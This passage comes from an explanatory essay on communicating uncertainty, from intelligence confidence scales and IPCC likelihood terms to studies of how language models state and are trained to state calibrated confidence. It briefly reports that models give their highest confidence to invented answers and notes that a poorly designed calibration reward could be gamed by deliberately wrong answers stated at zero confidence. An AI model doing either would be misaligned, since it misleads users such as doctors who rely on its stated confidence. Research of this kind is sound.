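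Some specialists think it makes no sense to combine a high likelihood with low confidence. The National Intelligence University gives an invented example, in which analysts judge with low confidence that one country "almost certainly" will invade another, and calls it nonsensical because the same factors support both ratings. Yet a doctor who runs no tests can be nearly certain that a patient does not have a rare disease, and the al-Kibar judgment similarly relied on strong background knowledge.

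The objection does expose a problem with the wording. In the 2007 Iran estimate, low confidence means that the information is too poor for solid inferences, but the officials had drawn a firm one. It would have been clearer to say, "We have inferred this but have not seen direct evidence of it."

### Two survey experiments

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people could use their three components. They first surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College, most of them military officers. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel because of a reported terrorist plot. Friedman and Zeckhauser randomly varied the stated probability that the intelligence was right, by 15 percentage points, and whether the description gave a good or bad report on each component. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether leaders should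 act, whether they should gather more information, and whether acting would be unethical or hard to defend in public.

Probability and each of the three components significantly affected at least two of these ratings. Better evidence increased support for acting only slightly, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). It made more difference to whether participants thought the action would be hard to defend, which fits Bush's reasoning. Responsiveness mattered most to whether they wanted more information, and its effect there was twice as large as on any other rating. The average ratings for gathering more information were:

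| | More study could change the estimate | More study is unlikely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysts disagree** | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| **Analysts largely agree** | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When analysts disagreed, participants wanted more information even if it probably wouldn't change the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible. But a leader may learn more by asking the analysts why they disagree than by waiting for new reports.

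In the other experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each made ten political forecasts. For each forecast, they gave a probability and rated on five-point scales how much reliable information they had, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much further study might change their answer. The three ratings were the same for only 17% of forecasts and differed by at least three points for 25%.

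These differences followed a pattern. For example, participants said they had unusually little evidence about whether al-Qaeda's leader would be killed or captured, and that further study was especially unlikely to change their view on whether Congress would pass gun control. On Hillary Clinton's chances of becoming president in 2016, they said they had plenty of reliable evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but also that there was unusually wide room for disagreement.

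Untrained people can therefore tell the components apart. The experiment did not test whether their ratings were accurate, which would require checking, for instance, whether forecasts they called unlikely to change stayed the same.

### The search for bin Laden

In spring 2011, President Barack Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team searching for him put the chance at 95%, Morell said 60%, and others said 80%, 40% or 30%. Obama complained that the range of estimates gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

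Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in their 2014 article that Obama should have had a single figure, because a range of probabilities always implies one. Suppose one urn has 40% red marbles and another has 80%, and you pick an urn without knowing which it is. Your chance of drawing red is the average, 60%. If you acted on any other figure, you would be treating one urn as more likely without reason. A figure of 67%, for example, would be right if you thought the 80% urn was twice as likely as the other. By the same reasoning, estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69% if they are equally credible. Obama's 50/50 gave too much weight to the lowest estimates, one of which came from a team told to be sceptical.

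Many people would still prefer to bet on an urn they know is 60% red. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this aversion to ambiguity a fallacy. They accept that a leader may be cautious about bad outcomes, but think this caution should not change the probability.

The argument is convincing when someone has to make a single choice now, but Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge in a footnote that it does not apply to deciding whether to wait. "Between 0 and 100%" and a carefully researched "50%" imply the same bet today, but the first is a much better reason to look for more information.

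The analysts must also have the same evidence. Suppose two analysts start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises her estimate to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40%. Their average is 35%, but somebody who knew both facts should be more worried than either of them. If the two signs are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84%.

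When many decisions depend on the same estimate, a single figure also doesn't show how widely the overall result could vary. If a hospital gives 100 patients a drug that it knows works 60% of the time, about 60 will benefit. If the true rate is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, the expected number is still 60, but the result will probably be near 40 or near 80. A hospital that wants to avoid a very bad result has to consider this difference, even though a doctor treating one patient can ignore it.

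In 2014 Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted analysts to report one probability and one statement of responsiveness, and thought that other kinds of confidence should have little influence on decisions. Their later article gives the reliability of evidence and the range of opinion a larger role, because leaders also have to justify what they do. But responsiveness best explains why Bush and Obama acted differently. Analysts were more certain about al-Kibar than about Abbottabad, and had better evidence and less disagreement. Bush could wait and learn more. By spring 2011 Obama had few ways left to learn more, and each week increased the risk that bin Laden would leave, so he ordered the raid.

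### Climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also uses two scales. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement on it as low, medium or high. Together, these ratings determine a confidence level, from very low to very high. Evidence and agreement correspond roughly to Friedman and Zeckhauser's first two components.

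Likelihood is a separate scale of probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "virtually certain" at least 99%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. Authors normally assign a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high, and then they don't have to state the confidence. A report that combines near-certainty with low confidence, like the one on al-Kibar, would therefore be unusual. Readers avoid a puzzling combination, but they have to know the convention to realize that "likely" on its own implies good evidence.

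Many readers misunderstand even the likelihood terms. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews experiments in which people took the IPCC's terms for high probabilities to mean lower percentages than intended, and its terms for low probabilities to mean higher ones. Showing them the IPCC's table of percentages helped only slightly.

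Readers did better in *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, where most participants interpreted the terms broadly correctly, though some found them vague and asked for the numbers as well. The paper also cites earlier findings that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is severe, and that printing percentages next to the words improves understanding.

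The American terms have similar problems. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of presenting them on 924 people and found that the current scheme did not produce the shared understanding that national security requires. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of the same data, describes the original scoring as arguably too strict but agrees with that conclusion. Analysts may not use the scale much either. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it.

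An AI assistant that learns from all these documents faces a further difficulty because "likely" has different meanings in them. It means 55% to 80% in a US intelligence report and at least 66% in a climate report, while in a Core GRADE summary it means moderate certainty and has no percentage.

### Gains and costs

With separate scales, a hospital can check an assistant's probabilities against outcomes, and a doctor can check its account of the evidence against the studies. When the assistant is wrong, they can also tell more easily whether the evidence was poor or the assistant misjudged what good evidence implied.

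The main danger is that users will count weak evidence twice. Suppose the assistant has already lowered its estimate from 85% to 70% because the studies are small. If it also reports low confidence, the doctor may treat the 70% as 55%. Friedman and Zeckhauser say that a confidence level should not by itself change how likely a decision maker thinks an outcome is. This is good advice only if the assistant's probabilities are calibrated even when the evidence is weak. If outcomes it rates at 70% with low confidence happen only 55% of the time, the doctor is right to lower the estimate.

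A second scale also adds another rating that the speaker can get wrong, and agencies have had trouble making it informative. The National Intelligence University reports that analysts appear to choose "moderate" confidence for most products. A vague level can also give an analyst an excuse when her forecast fails, because she can say she had only low confidence.

An assistant could avoid much of this by not using the word "confidence". It could say that the drug has a 70% chance of helping, that the only evidence is a study of ten patients with no comparison group, and that a trial due next month will probably raise the estimate to about 80% but may lower it to 50%. The doctor can check the description of the evidence today and see next month how far the estimate moved. Judging whether the 70% was calibrated would require results from many more patients.

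## How language models come to state a confidence

If an assistant tells a doctor that a drug has a 70% chance of helping, the 70% has to come from somewhere. Researchers get confidence figures from language models in four main ways:

| Source of the figure | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write this answer | Access to the model's probabilities |
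| Agreement between repeated answers | How often the model gives an answer with the same meaning | Several runs per question |
| A stated number | Which number the model writes when someone asks for one | Only the text |
| Hedging words | How sure the wording sounds | The text and a way to turn words into numbers |

Token probabilities depend on the exact wording of an answer. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, get around this by having the model answer first and then asking it whether the answer is correct. They compare the probabilities it gives to the two possible replies:

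confidence = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

For multiple-choice questions, researchers divide the probability of the chosen option by the total for all the options. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.15, the confidence in "Yes" is 0.80. On one set of yes-or-no questions, this division raised a small Gemma model's AUROC from 0.457, slightly worse than chance, to 0.788.

Another way to avoid the wording problem is to ask the model the same question several times. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) groups the answers by meaning and uses the largest group's share as the confidence, so if seven answers out of ten mean that the drug works, the confidence is 70%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues used a similar measure in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* and found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are remarkably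 well calibrated.

A stated number is the easiest measure of confidence to get, but it depends on how researchers ask for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three formats for the request, including a whole number from 0 to 100. Figures from two of the formats correlated at only 0.126, below the minimum of 0.60 that the researchers had set for treating stated confidence as a stable property of a model. *Asking Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a similar warning about token probabilities and recommends that researchers report exactly how they obtained each figure.

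### From the first experiments to current models

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to write a confidence level after its answers to arithmetic problems. They could not know the true chance that a particular answer was right, so they used the model's average accuracy on similar problems as the target. A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked chat models to state their confidence as a number. This number was usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. They also tried asking the models for several possible answers before the confidence figure.

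*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that on school mathematics problems, models mostly stated confidence levels between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, but were right much less often than that.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles, where accuracy was 58.6%, but nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern. One explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so accuracy falls faster than confidence as tasks get harder.

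One of their tests avoids the problem of judging a single answer. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for each guess. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. Over the whole test, models that write out their reasoning were much better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others, although their guesses were only slightly more accurate. In this test, unlike most medical questions, the evidence determines the right probability, so an accurate forecast and a good summary of the evidence give the same number.

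Other results also vary with the task. According to *BAS* (2026), leading models have almost no calibration error on multiple-choice medical exam questions but can be severely overconfident in harder settings. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured the confidence of models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they answered. Invented answers had the highest confidence, at 0.837 before and 0.758 after, while failures of reasoning had the lowest. A doctor should therefore not expect a model to report low confidence when it has invented a trial.

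*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* reports that models with similar accuracy often differ greatly in overconfidence, depending on how they acquired their ability.

### What ordinary training does to confidence

Training a language model to predict text encourages calibrated token probabilities. If 70% of the passages that begin a certain way continue with the same word, the model minimizes its error by giving that word a probability of 70%.

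Training that rewards correct answers can push the probability a model gives an answer above that answer's chance of being right. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and the only alternative has 30%. A model that gives the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a model that always gives the first answer is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, even though its chance of being right is still 70%.

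Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, cite earlier findings that training on human preferences also pushes stated confidence further towards certainty. In one common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. This comparison does not specify how probable either answer should be.

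Xie and colleagues trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data, which included examples of judging whether an answer is correct. These are averages over seven sets of questions:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Imitating correct answers | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
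| Preference pairs (DPO) | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues say that training on rewards and on preference pairs (DPO) made confidence less reliable. Their results support this only partly, because calibration error (ECE) fell under both methods and AUROC fell only under DPO. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which can bring a model's accuracy closer to its overconfident estimates even if it judges its own answers no better. The original model had also already been trained with rewards, so the experiment is stronger evidence that imitation can repair calibration than that rewards damage it.

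Training a model to answer correctly more often evidently does little to make its stated confidence more accurate. Wang and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model only for correct answers to mathematics problems. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 59.3% to 64.2%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.32. On other subjects, ECE rose from 0.47 to 0.52.

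Better calibration can also help a system decide when to look for evidence. Xie and colleagues had their models search for documents only when confidence in a first answer was below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the imitation-trained model searched on 58% of trivia questions and gained 95% of the accuracy it would have gained by always searching. The original model searched on 25% to 31% of questions at every threshold tested from 0.1 to 0.9, because its confidence was usually close to 0 or 1.

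### Training the stated number

Developers can also train stated confidence directly with a proper scoring rule. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with a version of the Brier score. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:". At that point a program reads the probability that the model gives to each whole number from 0 to 100 as the next token, and rescales these probabilities to total 1. It then checks the answer and calculates the loss:

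loss = Σ q_i × (y − i/100)²

Here q_i is the probability that the model writes the number i, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of writing "90" and a 40% chance of writing "50". If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.59. If it is right, the loss is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.11. The program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to the next question.

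For answers with a 70% chance of being right, the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on "70". Concentrating the probability on one number would also remove the ambiguity of a model that writes "80%" but was almost as likely to write "60%". The method needs only a right-or-wrong label for each answer, whereas Lin, Hilton and Evans had to estimate the chance of being right from similar problems.

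Li, Wu and colleagues trained three small models on questions that typically need several steps of reasoning. On new questions of the same kind, a Llama model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.48 to 0.04. Its average ECE across these and four other sets of questions fell from 0.28 to 0.11. A Qwen model improved much less, from 0.38 to 0.29.

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a method from Damani and colleagues, trains the answer and the number together. In the notation used here, with c for the stated confidence, the reward is

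reward = y − (c − y)²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². The model does best by stating c = p, and it also gains from finding answers that are more likely to be right, because p² grows with p. Without the first y in the formula, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

Neither formula includes evidence, which affects training only by helping to predict whether an answer is right. The assistant in the example gets 90% of its answers right when it finds trials and 50% when it finds none. It would earn an average reward of 0.49 by stating 70% every time, and 0.53 by stating 90% when it finds trials and 50% when it doesn't. The model therefore learns to take account of whether it found trials.

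But if answers based on small studies are right as often as answers based on large ones, the size of the studies doesn't change the best confidence to state. And if a drug's name predicted correct answers as well as the trials did, a model that relied on the name would get just as high a reward.

#### How well the training works

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the confidence numbers it outputs. Wang and colleagues found that before training, three models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. They also proved that the training signal for each number is proportional to how often the model outputs it, so a model that almost never outputs "20%" gets little training in when to use it.

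RLCR reduced their Qwen model's ECE from 0.34 to 0.14 in mathematics, but only from 0.47 to 0.31 in other subjects. To widen the range of confidences the model states, they first trained it to imitate examples with confidence labels. Each label is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of the particular answer (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 40 of 50 attempts, its correct answers are labelled 90% and its wrong ones 40%, which average to 80% across the 50 attempts. The examples include equal numbers of each label. Adding this stage before RLCR reduced ECE to 0.09 in mathematics and 0.18 in other subjects.

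Even when the training target is accuracy, a model may learn something else. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They read each prediction from the model's internal state with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns many numbers into one. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04), but after training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on new topics.

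On questions unlike the training data, however, the prediction mostly followed how consistently the model chose the same option. For one Qwen model tested on new medical topics, the prediction's correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On new arithmetic topics, which were much closer to the training problems, it was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. In medicine, the trained prediction was often high even when the model reliably picked the same wrong option, which is the kind of error a doctor most needs a warning about.

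### The internal signal and the stated number

Miao and Ungar investigated why a model's stated confidence is so often wrong even though its internal state contains useful information about its accuracy. As a model reads a question, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations, which together define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar looked for the direction in which this point moves as accuracy rises and the direction in which it moves as stated confidence rises. To measure accuracy, they had the model attempt each question 50 times and calculated the share of attempts it got right.

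In a Qwen model, the position along the accuracy direction correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though nobody had asked the model about its confidence. But this direction was almost at right angles to the one for stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. The model therefore seems to make little use of the information about accuracy when it states its confidence.

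Two directions at right angles can still carry related information if activations along them tend to vary together. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each property, since a single pair might miss a link. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random sets.

The alignment also depended on how the model was asked for its confidence. When the model only rated its chance of solving a problem, directions calculated by a second method were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same response, the directions were partly opposed in some layers, with a similarity as low as −0.63. This is a reason to ask for confidence separately from the solution.

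Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy signal to correct the stated number. For each problem, a probe estimates the model's accuracy before it answers. A program then shifts the activations along the stated-confidence direction by the amount that, on earlier problems, made the model state about that figure. On competition mathematics, this reduced ECE in all three models:

| Model | Stated confidence | After steering |
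|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information but do not report it. This is plausible, but the probe was trained on problems with known answers, so some of the improvement comes from those answers rather than from the model. Each steered figure is also an average over 50 responses. The models are small, and it is an open question whether the same separation exists in the largest models.

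A related experiment shows that internal confidence can affect whether a model answers, as well as the confidence it states. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes steering a Gemma model's internal confidence up and down while it had the option not to answer. The share of questions it declined fell from 66.5% at the lowest setting to 7.0% at the highest. Accuracy on the questions it did answer changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

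### Matching words to internal uncertainty

A model whose words match its internal uncertainty, as Yona and colleagues want, can still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions the same way every time, always says "I am certain," and gets 60 of them right. Its words match its consistency perfectly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40.

Yax and colleagues use a formula that shows how far apart the two can be on a single question. For a question with M options,

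consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out they are. It is 0 if the model always picks the same option and log M if it picks all of them equally often. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of three others, including the right one, a probability of 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01. A faithful report would sound confident, and a calibrated one would not.

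Conversely, the assistant that always states 70% confidence is calibrated, but the doctor can't tell from its confidence which answers would change if she asked again.

Current models do not reliably meet even the faithfulness target. One possible explanation is that a model uses hedging words in its own way, so that its "perhaps" means what a person would call "probably". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. For each model and hedging phrase, the researchers calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing that phrase, then checked whether these averages held on other questions.

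It worked fairly well on new questions from the same set. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but rose to 0.26 on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases were so similar in meaning that they conveyed little about its confidence.

Models seemed to rank their phrases in a consistent order, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Excluding unhedged sentences lowered the average correlation between one model's rankings on different sets of questions from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from whether it chooses "perhaps" or "probably".

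### Reasoning and retrieval

Training confidence on one kind of task may not help on another. *Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes tasks that mainly require reasoning from retrieval tasks, which mainly require finding or copying information. Confidence training carried over from one task to another of the same kind. But training on retrieval tasks did not carry over to reasoning tasks, and training across the two kinds made both calibration and accuracy worse.

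*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a program on features of the reasoning that models write when judging their confidence. When trained on one set of mathematics problems, the program performed better than chance on another, with an average AUROC of 0.66, but its performance fell to chance when it was trained on calculation and tested on factual recall, or the reverse.

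Calibration learned in one subject may partly carry over to others. RLCR training on mathematics also reduced calibration error on other subjects, including factual questions, though by less than in mathematics.

*Confidence is Not Universal* proposes splitting confidence into two parts, one for uncertainty about the reasoning and one for uncertainty about where the relevant evidence is. With this split, imitation training alone made confidence carry over between the two families.

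To answer the doctor's question, the assistant must both find the right trial and interpret it correctly for this patient. Suppose it has a 95% chance of finding the trial and, if it does, a 70% chance of interpreting it correctly. Its overall chance of answering correctly is then about 67%. From the separate figures, the doctor could see that her time is better spent on the interpretation than on another search. Neither figure measures the quality of the trial, because an assistant can be certain that it has found the right passage in a badly run study.

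## Whether stated confidence follows the evidence

Researchers can test whether a model's confidence depends on its evidence by asking the same question several times with different evidence and recording the confidence each time. Confidence that tracks accuracy should change only as much as the model's rate of right answers does, while confidence that tracks evidence quality should fall when the evidence gets weaker, even if the model keeps giving the right answer.

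### Changing the supporting text

Kim and colleagues tried this with two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They took science, trivia and school mathematics questions that came with a supporting text, and altered the text in several ways. For mathematics, the text was an explanation of the solution. These are GPT-3.5's results for science and mathematics:

| Text shown to the model | Science: confidence | Science: accuracy | Maths: confidence | Maths: accuracy |
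|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 7.8% |
| The original text | 94.3% | 84.1% | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| About half of the original | 92.8% | 77.0% | 96.0% | 66.6% |
| The original plus false versions of half its sentences | 94.5% | 84.7% | 94.9% | 77.7% |
| The right answer, reached by luck or bad reasoning | 83.5% | 85.4% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| A text about another question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 76.5% | 6.6% |
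| False sentences in place of the true ones | 82.7% | 57.2% | 93.1% | 2.3% |

Good evidence raised both confidence and accuracy. But when GPT-3.5 was given a false solution to a mathematics problem, its confidence rose from 74.0% to 93.1% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The model had what it needed to find the mistake, because anyone can check a school mathematics solution line by line. This weakens the possible defence that a detailed solution is normally a good reason for confidence. GPT-4o did slightly better. The false solutions lowered its confidence from 92.4% to 88.3% and its accuracy from 24.0% to 16.5%.

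In another test, Kim and colleagues varied how trustworthy the text seemed but kept the right answer in every version. In one comparison, the text came from either a reputable source or an anonymous online post. Across this and three similar comparisons, the models stated higher confidence when the evidence seemed stronger. Yet they answered more accurately with the less credible source, so their confidence followed the apparent quality of the evidence rather than their accuracy.

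Most doctors would want an assistant to be less confident in claims from an anonymous post. This test would penalize that caution because the anonymous posts in the test were always right.

### Asking for the grade

A label such as "reputable" makes the quality of a source obvious. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether models could grade the evidence for a medical claim without such a hint. All 22 models were open-weight, so anyone can download them and examine their activations. They ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and some had extra training in medicine or reasoning.

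Each model read a one-sentence claim and had to rate the evidence for it as high, moderate, low or very low. Separately, a simple program learned to predict the grade from the model's activations at the last token of the claim. The program trained on 14,425 claims, and the test used another 3,093. The table gives median results, along with the score for always answering "low", which was the right grade for 1,501 of the test claims:

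| Source of the grade | Accuracy | Correlation with the true grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 22.2% | −0.03 |
| Stated by the model after eight examples | 21.8% | 0.08 |
| Predicted from the model's activations | 47% | 0.34 |
| Random guess | 25% | 0 |
| Always "low" | 48.5% | None |

Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models' activations contain information about evidence strength that the models do not express. The accuracy figures are weak support for this, since always answering "low" is more accurate than the typical prediction from activations. The correlations are more convincing, because the predictions put the claims in roughly the right order, while the stated grades were almost unrelated to the true ones.

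However, most of the signal seems to come from the wording of the claims. A program that only counted words and short strings of letters had an AUROC of 0.789, compared with 0.718 for one that used the activations, and combining the two did worse than the word counts alone. When the program that used activations was trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, its AUROC fell to 0.520, close to chance. It also worked best on the smallest model. So the activations may reflect what kind of source a claim sounds like it came from rather than how good the evidence is.

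The true grades are also questionable. About 96% of the graded claims came from a single database of randomized trials. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials against one another by risk of bias, counting roughly the best quarter as moderate, the middle half as low and the rest as very low, so a well-run trial could get a low grade because other trials in the database were better. Of the 513 claims with a high grade, nearly 400 described standard practices that a later trial overturned. Their grade reflects how well supported they appeared before that trial.

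The models also saw no studies. A Cochrane reviewer could not grade a body of evidence from one sentence either, and would say so, but the prompt allowed only the four grades. The experiment does not show that models cannot grade studies they are given. The models were also small or fairly old, and Tayebi Arasteh accepts that other prompts or a little training might narrow the gap. Even so, a doctor who asked one of these models for a grade would usually have received a worthless one.

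Tayebi Arasteh also tested whether the signal actually tracked truth, using a set of claims in which grade and truth were unrelated. The direction in the activations that tracked the grade predicted truth no better than chance, which suggests that the model represents the two separately. But only high and low grades remained in this set, and the program could tell them apart almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.999), probably because it had learned to recognize the sources' writing styles.

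### Diagnosis from a written case

For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short cases in which the patient's memory problems came from either an Alzheimer-type disease or depression. The evidence, which was included in the prompt, pointed strongly or moderately to one of these, or equally to both. It was also clear, conflicting or incomplete. Nazzal gave each case to GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, with three wordings of the prompt. The model chose a diagnosis and gave the probability that its diagnosis was right.

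Excluding evenly balanced cases, the model was right 93.5% of the time, and its average confidence was 78.4%. Its confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell by about five percentage points when information was missing. Conflicting evidence had almost no effect on confidence.

The model made most of its mistakes in one condition, where the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer-type disease but also included signs of depression. There it got four of nine answers right (44.4%), with an average confidence of 72.8%. The nine answers came from only three cases with three wordings each, so the exact gap between accuracy and confidence means little. But in the mirror-image condition, where the evidence favoured depression, the model got every answer right with almost the same average confidence, 75.6%. A doctor could therefore hardly have told from the model's confidence which kind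 of conflict it handled badly.

GPT-5.5, a newer and stronger model, diagnosed every one of these cases correctly with an average confidence of 78.6%, which is more than 20 points too low as a prediction of its score. But Nazzal wrote the evidence in each case to favour one diagnosis and counted that diagnosis as correct, so accuracy on this test measures whether a model can tell which way the evidence points, not whether it can predict what is wrong with a patient. Some real patients with the same mixed signs would have the other condition, so 79% might be a sensible level of confidence for a real patient even though it is a poor one for the test.

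### Calibration across evidence states

Li and colleagues specify how much confidence should change when the evidence does. For an evidence state x (a question with the available evidence), let p(x) be the chance that the model will answer correctly and c(x) its confidence before it answers. Evidence-state calibration has two criteria:

- **Calibration:** among all evidence states with the same confidence c, the average chance of success is c.
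- **Evidence sensitivity:** between any two evidence states of the same question, confidence changes by as much as the chance of success, so c(x₂) − c(x₁) ≈ p(x₂) − p(x₁).

They prove that the average squared error in confidence has two parts. For a single question, where a bar means the average over its evidence states, the result is equivalent to

average of (c − p)² = (c̄ − p̄)² + variance of (c − p)

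The first part is the squared error in the average confidence for the question. The second part is zero only if confidence changes by exactly as much as the chance of success. Suppose an assistant diagnoses a patient correctly 20% of the time from the medical history and 100% of the time with a biopsy as well. If it states 60% confidence both times, it is calibrated and the first part is zero, but the second is 0.16. If it states 10% and then 90%, the first part is 0.01 and the second is zero. The second criterion therefore rules out an assistant whose confidence never changes, which calibration alone does not.

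#### How SuffiCE works

Li and colleagues train models to meet both criteria with a method called SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation):

1. For each question, they create several evidence states by showing different parts of the evidence. For a patient, they might show the history alone, or the history with an X-ray.
2. The model answers ten times from each state, and the share of right answers, p̂, serves as an estimate of its chance of success.
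3. A copy of the model reads the same state and chooses between "A" (answer now) and "S" (seek more information). Its confidence is c = p(A) / (p(A) + p(S)), from the probabilities it gives to the two letters.
4. Training adjusts the copy to reduce the loss −p̂ log c − (1 − p̂) log(1 − c).

This loss is a proper scoring rule, and reducing it also lowers a limit on both parts of the error.

The tests used real emergency patients with one of four abdominal diseases, diagnostic cases based on exam questions, and questions that require three Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. The table gives the results for Kimi K2.6, the only one of the four models outside the Qwen family. The Brier score here compares confidence with the share of ten answers that were right. Sensitivity is the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success as evidence is added.

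| Source of the confidence figure | Patients: Brier | Patients: sensitivity | Exam cases: Brier | Exam cases: sensitivity | Wikipedia: Brier | Wikipedia: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.131 | 0.25 | 0.162 | 0.37 | 0.174 | 0.41 |
| Probability of "A" before training | 0.219 | 0.32 | 0.223 | 0.41 | 0.184 | 0.43 |
| The same, rescaled to fit past results | 0.124 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.44 | 0.142 | 0.43 |
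| SuffiCE | 0.105 | 0.47 | 0.141 | 0.47 | 0.134 | 0.63 |

SuffiCE had the best scores on these measures for all four models. For Kimi, however, rescaling alone produced more than four fifths of the improvement in the Brier score. Training on different evidence states matters more for sensitivity, which rescaling barely improved and sometimes reduced.

A case of Hirschsprung disease, in which part of a baby's bowel lacks nerve cells, shows the difference in a smaller Qwen model:

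| Evidence | Share of answers right | Confidence before training | SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and physical examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The X-ray suggests a blockage, but only the biopsy confirms the disease. The untrained model's stated confidence was close to 100% from the start. SuffiCE's 50% for the history alone is still much too high, but a doctor who saw it would at least know that another test is worthwhile.

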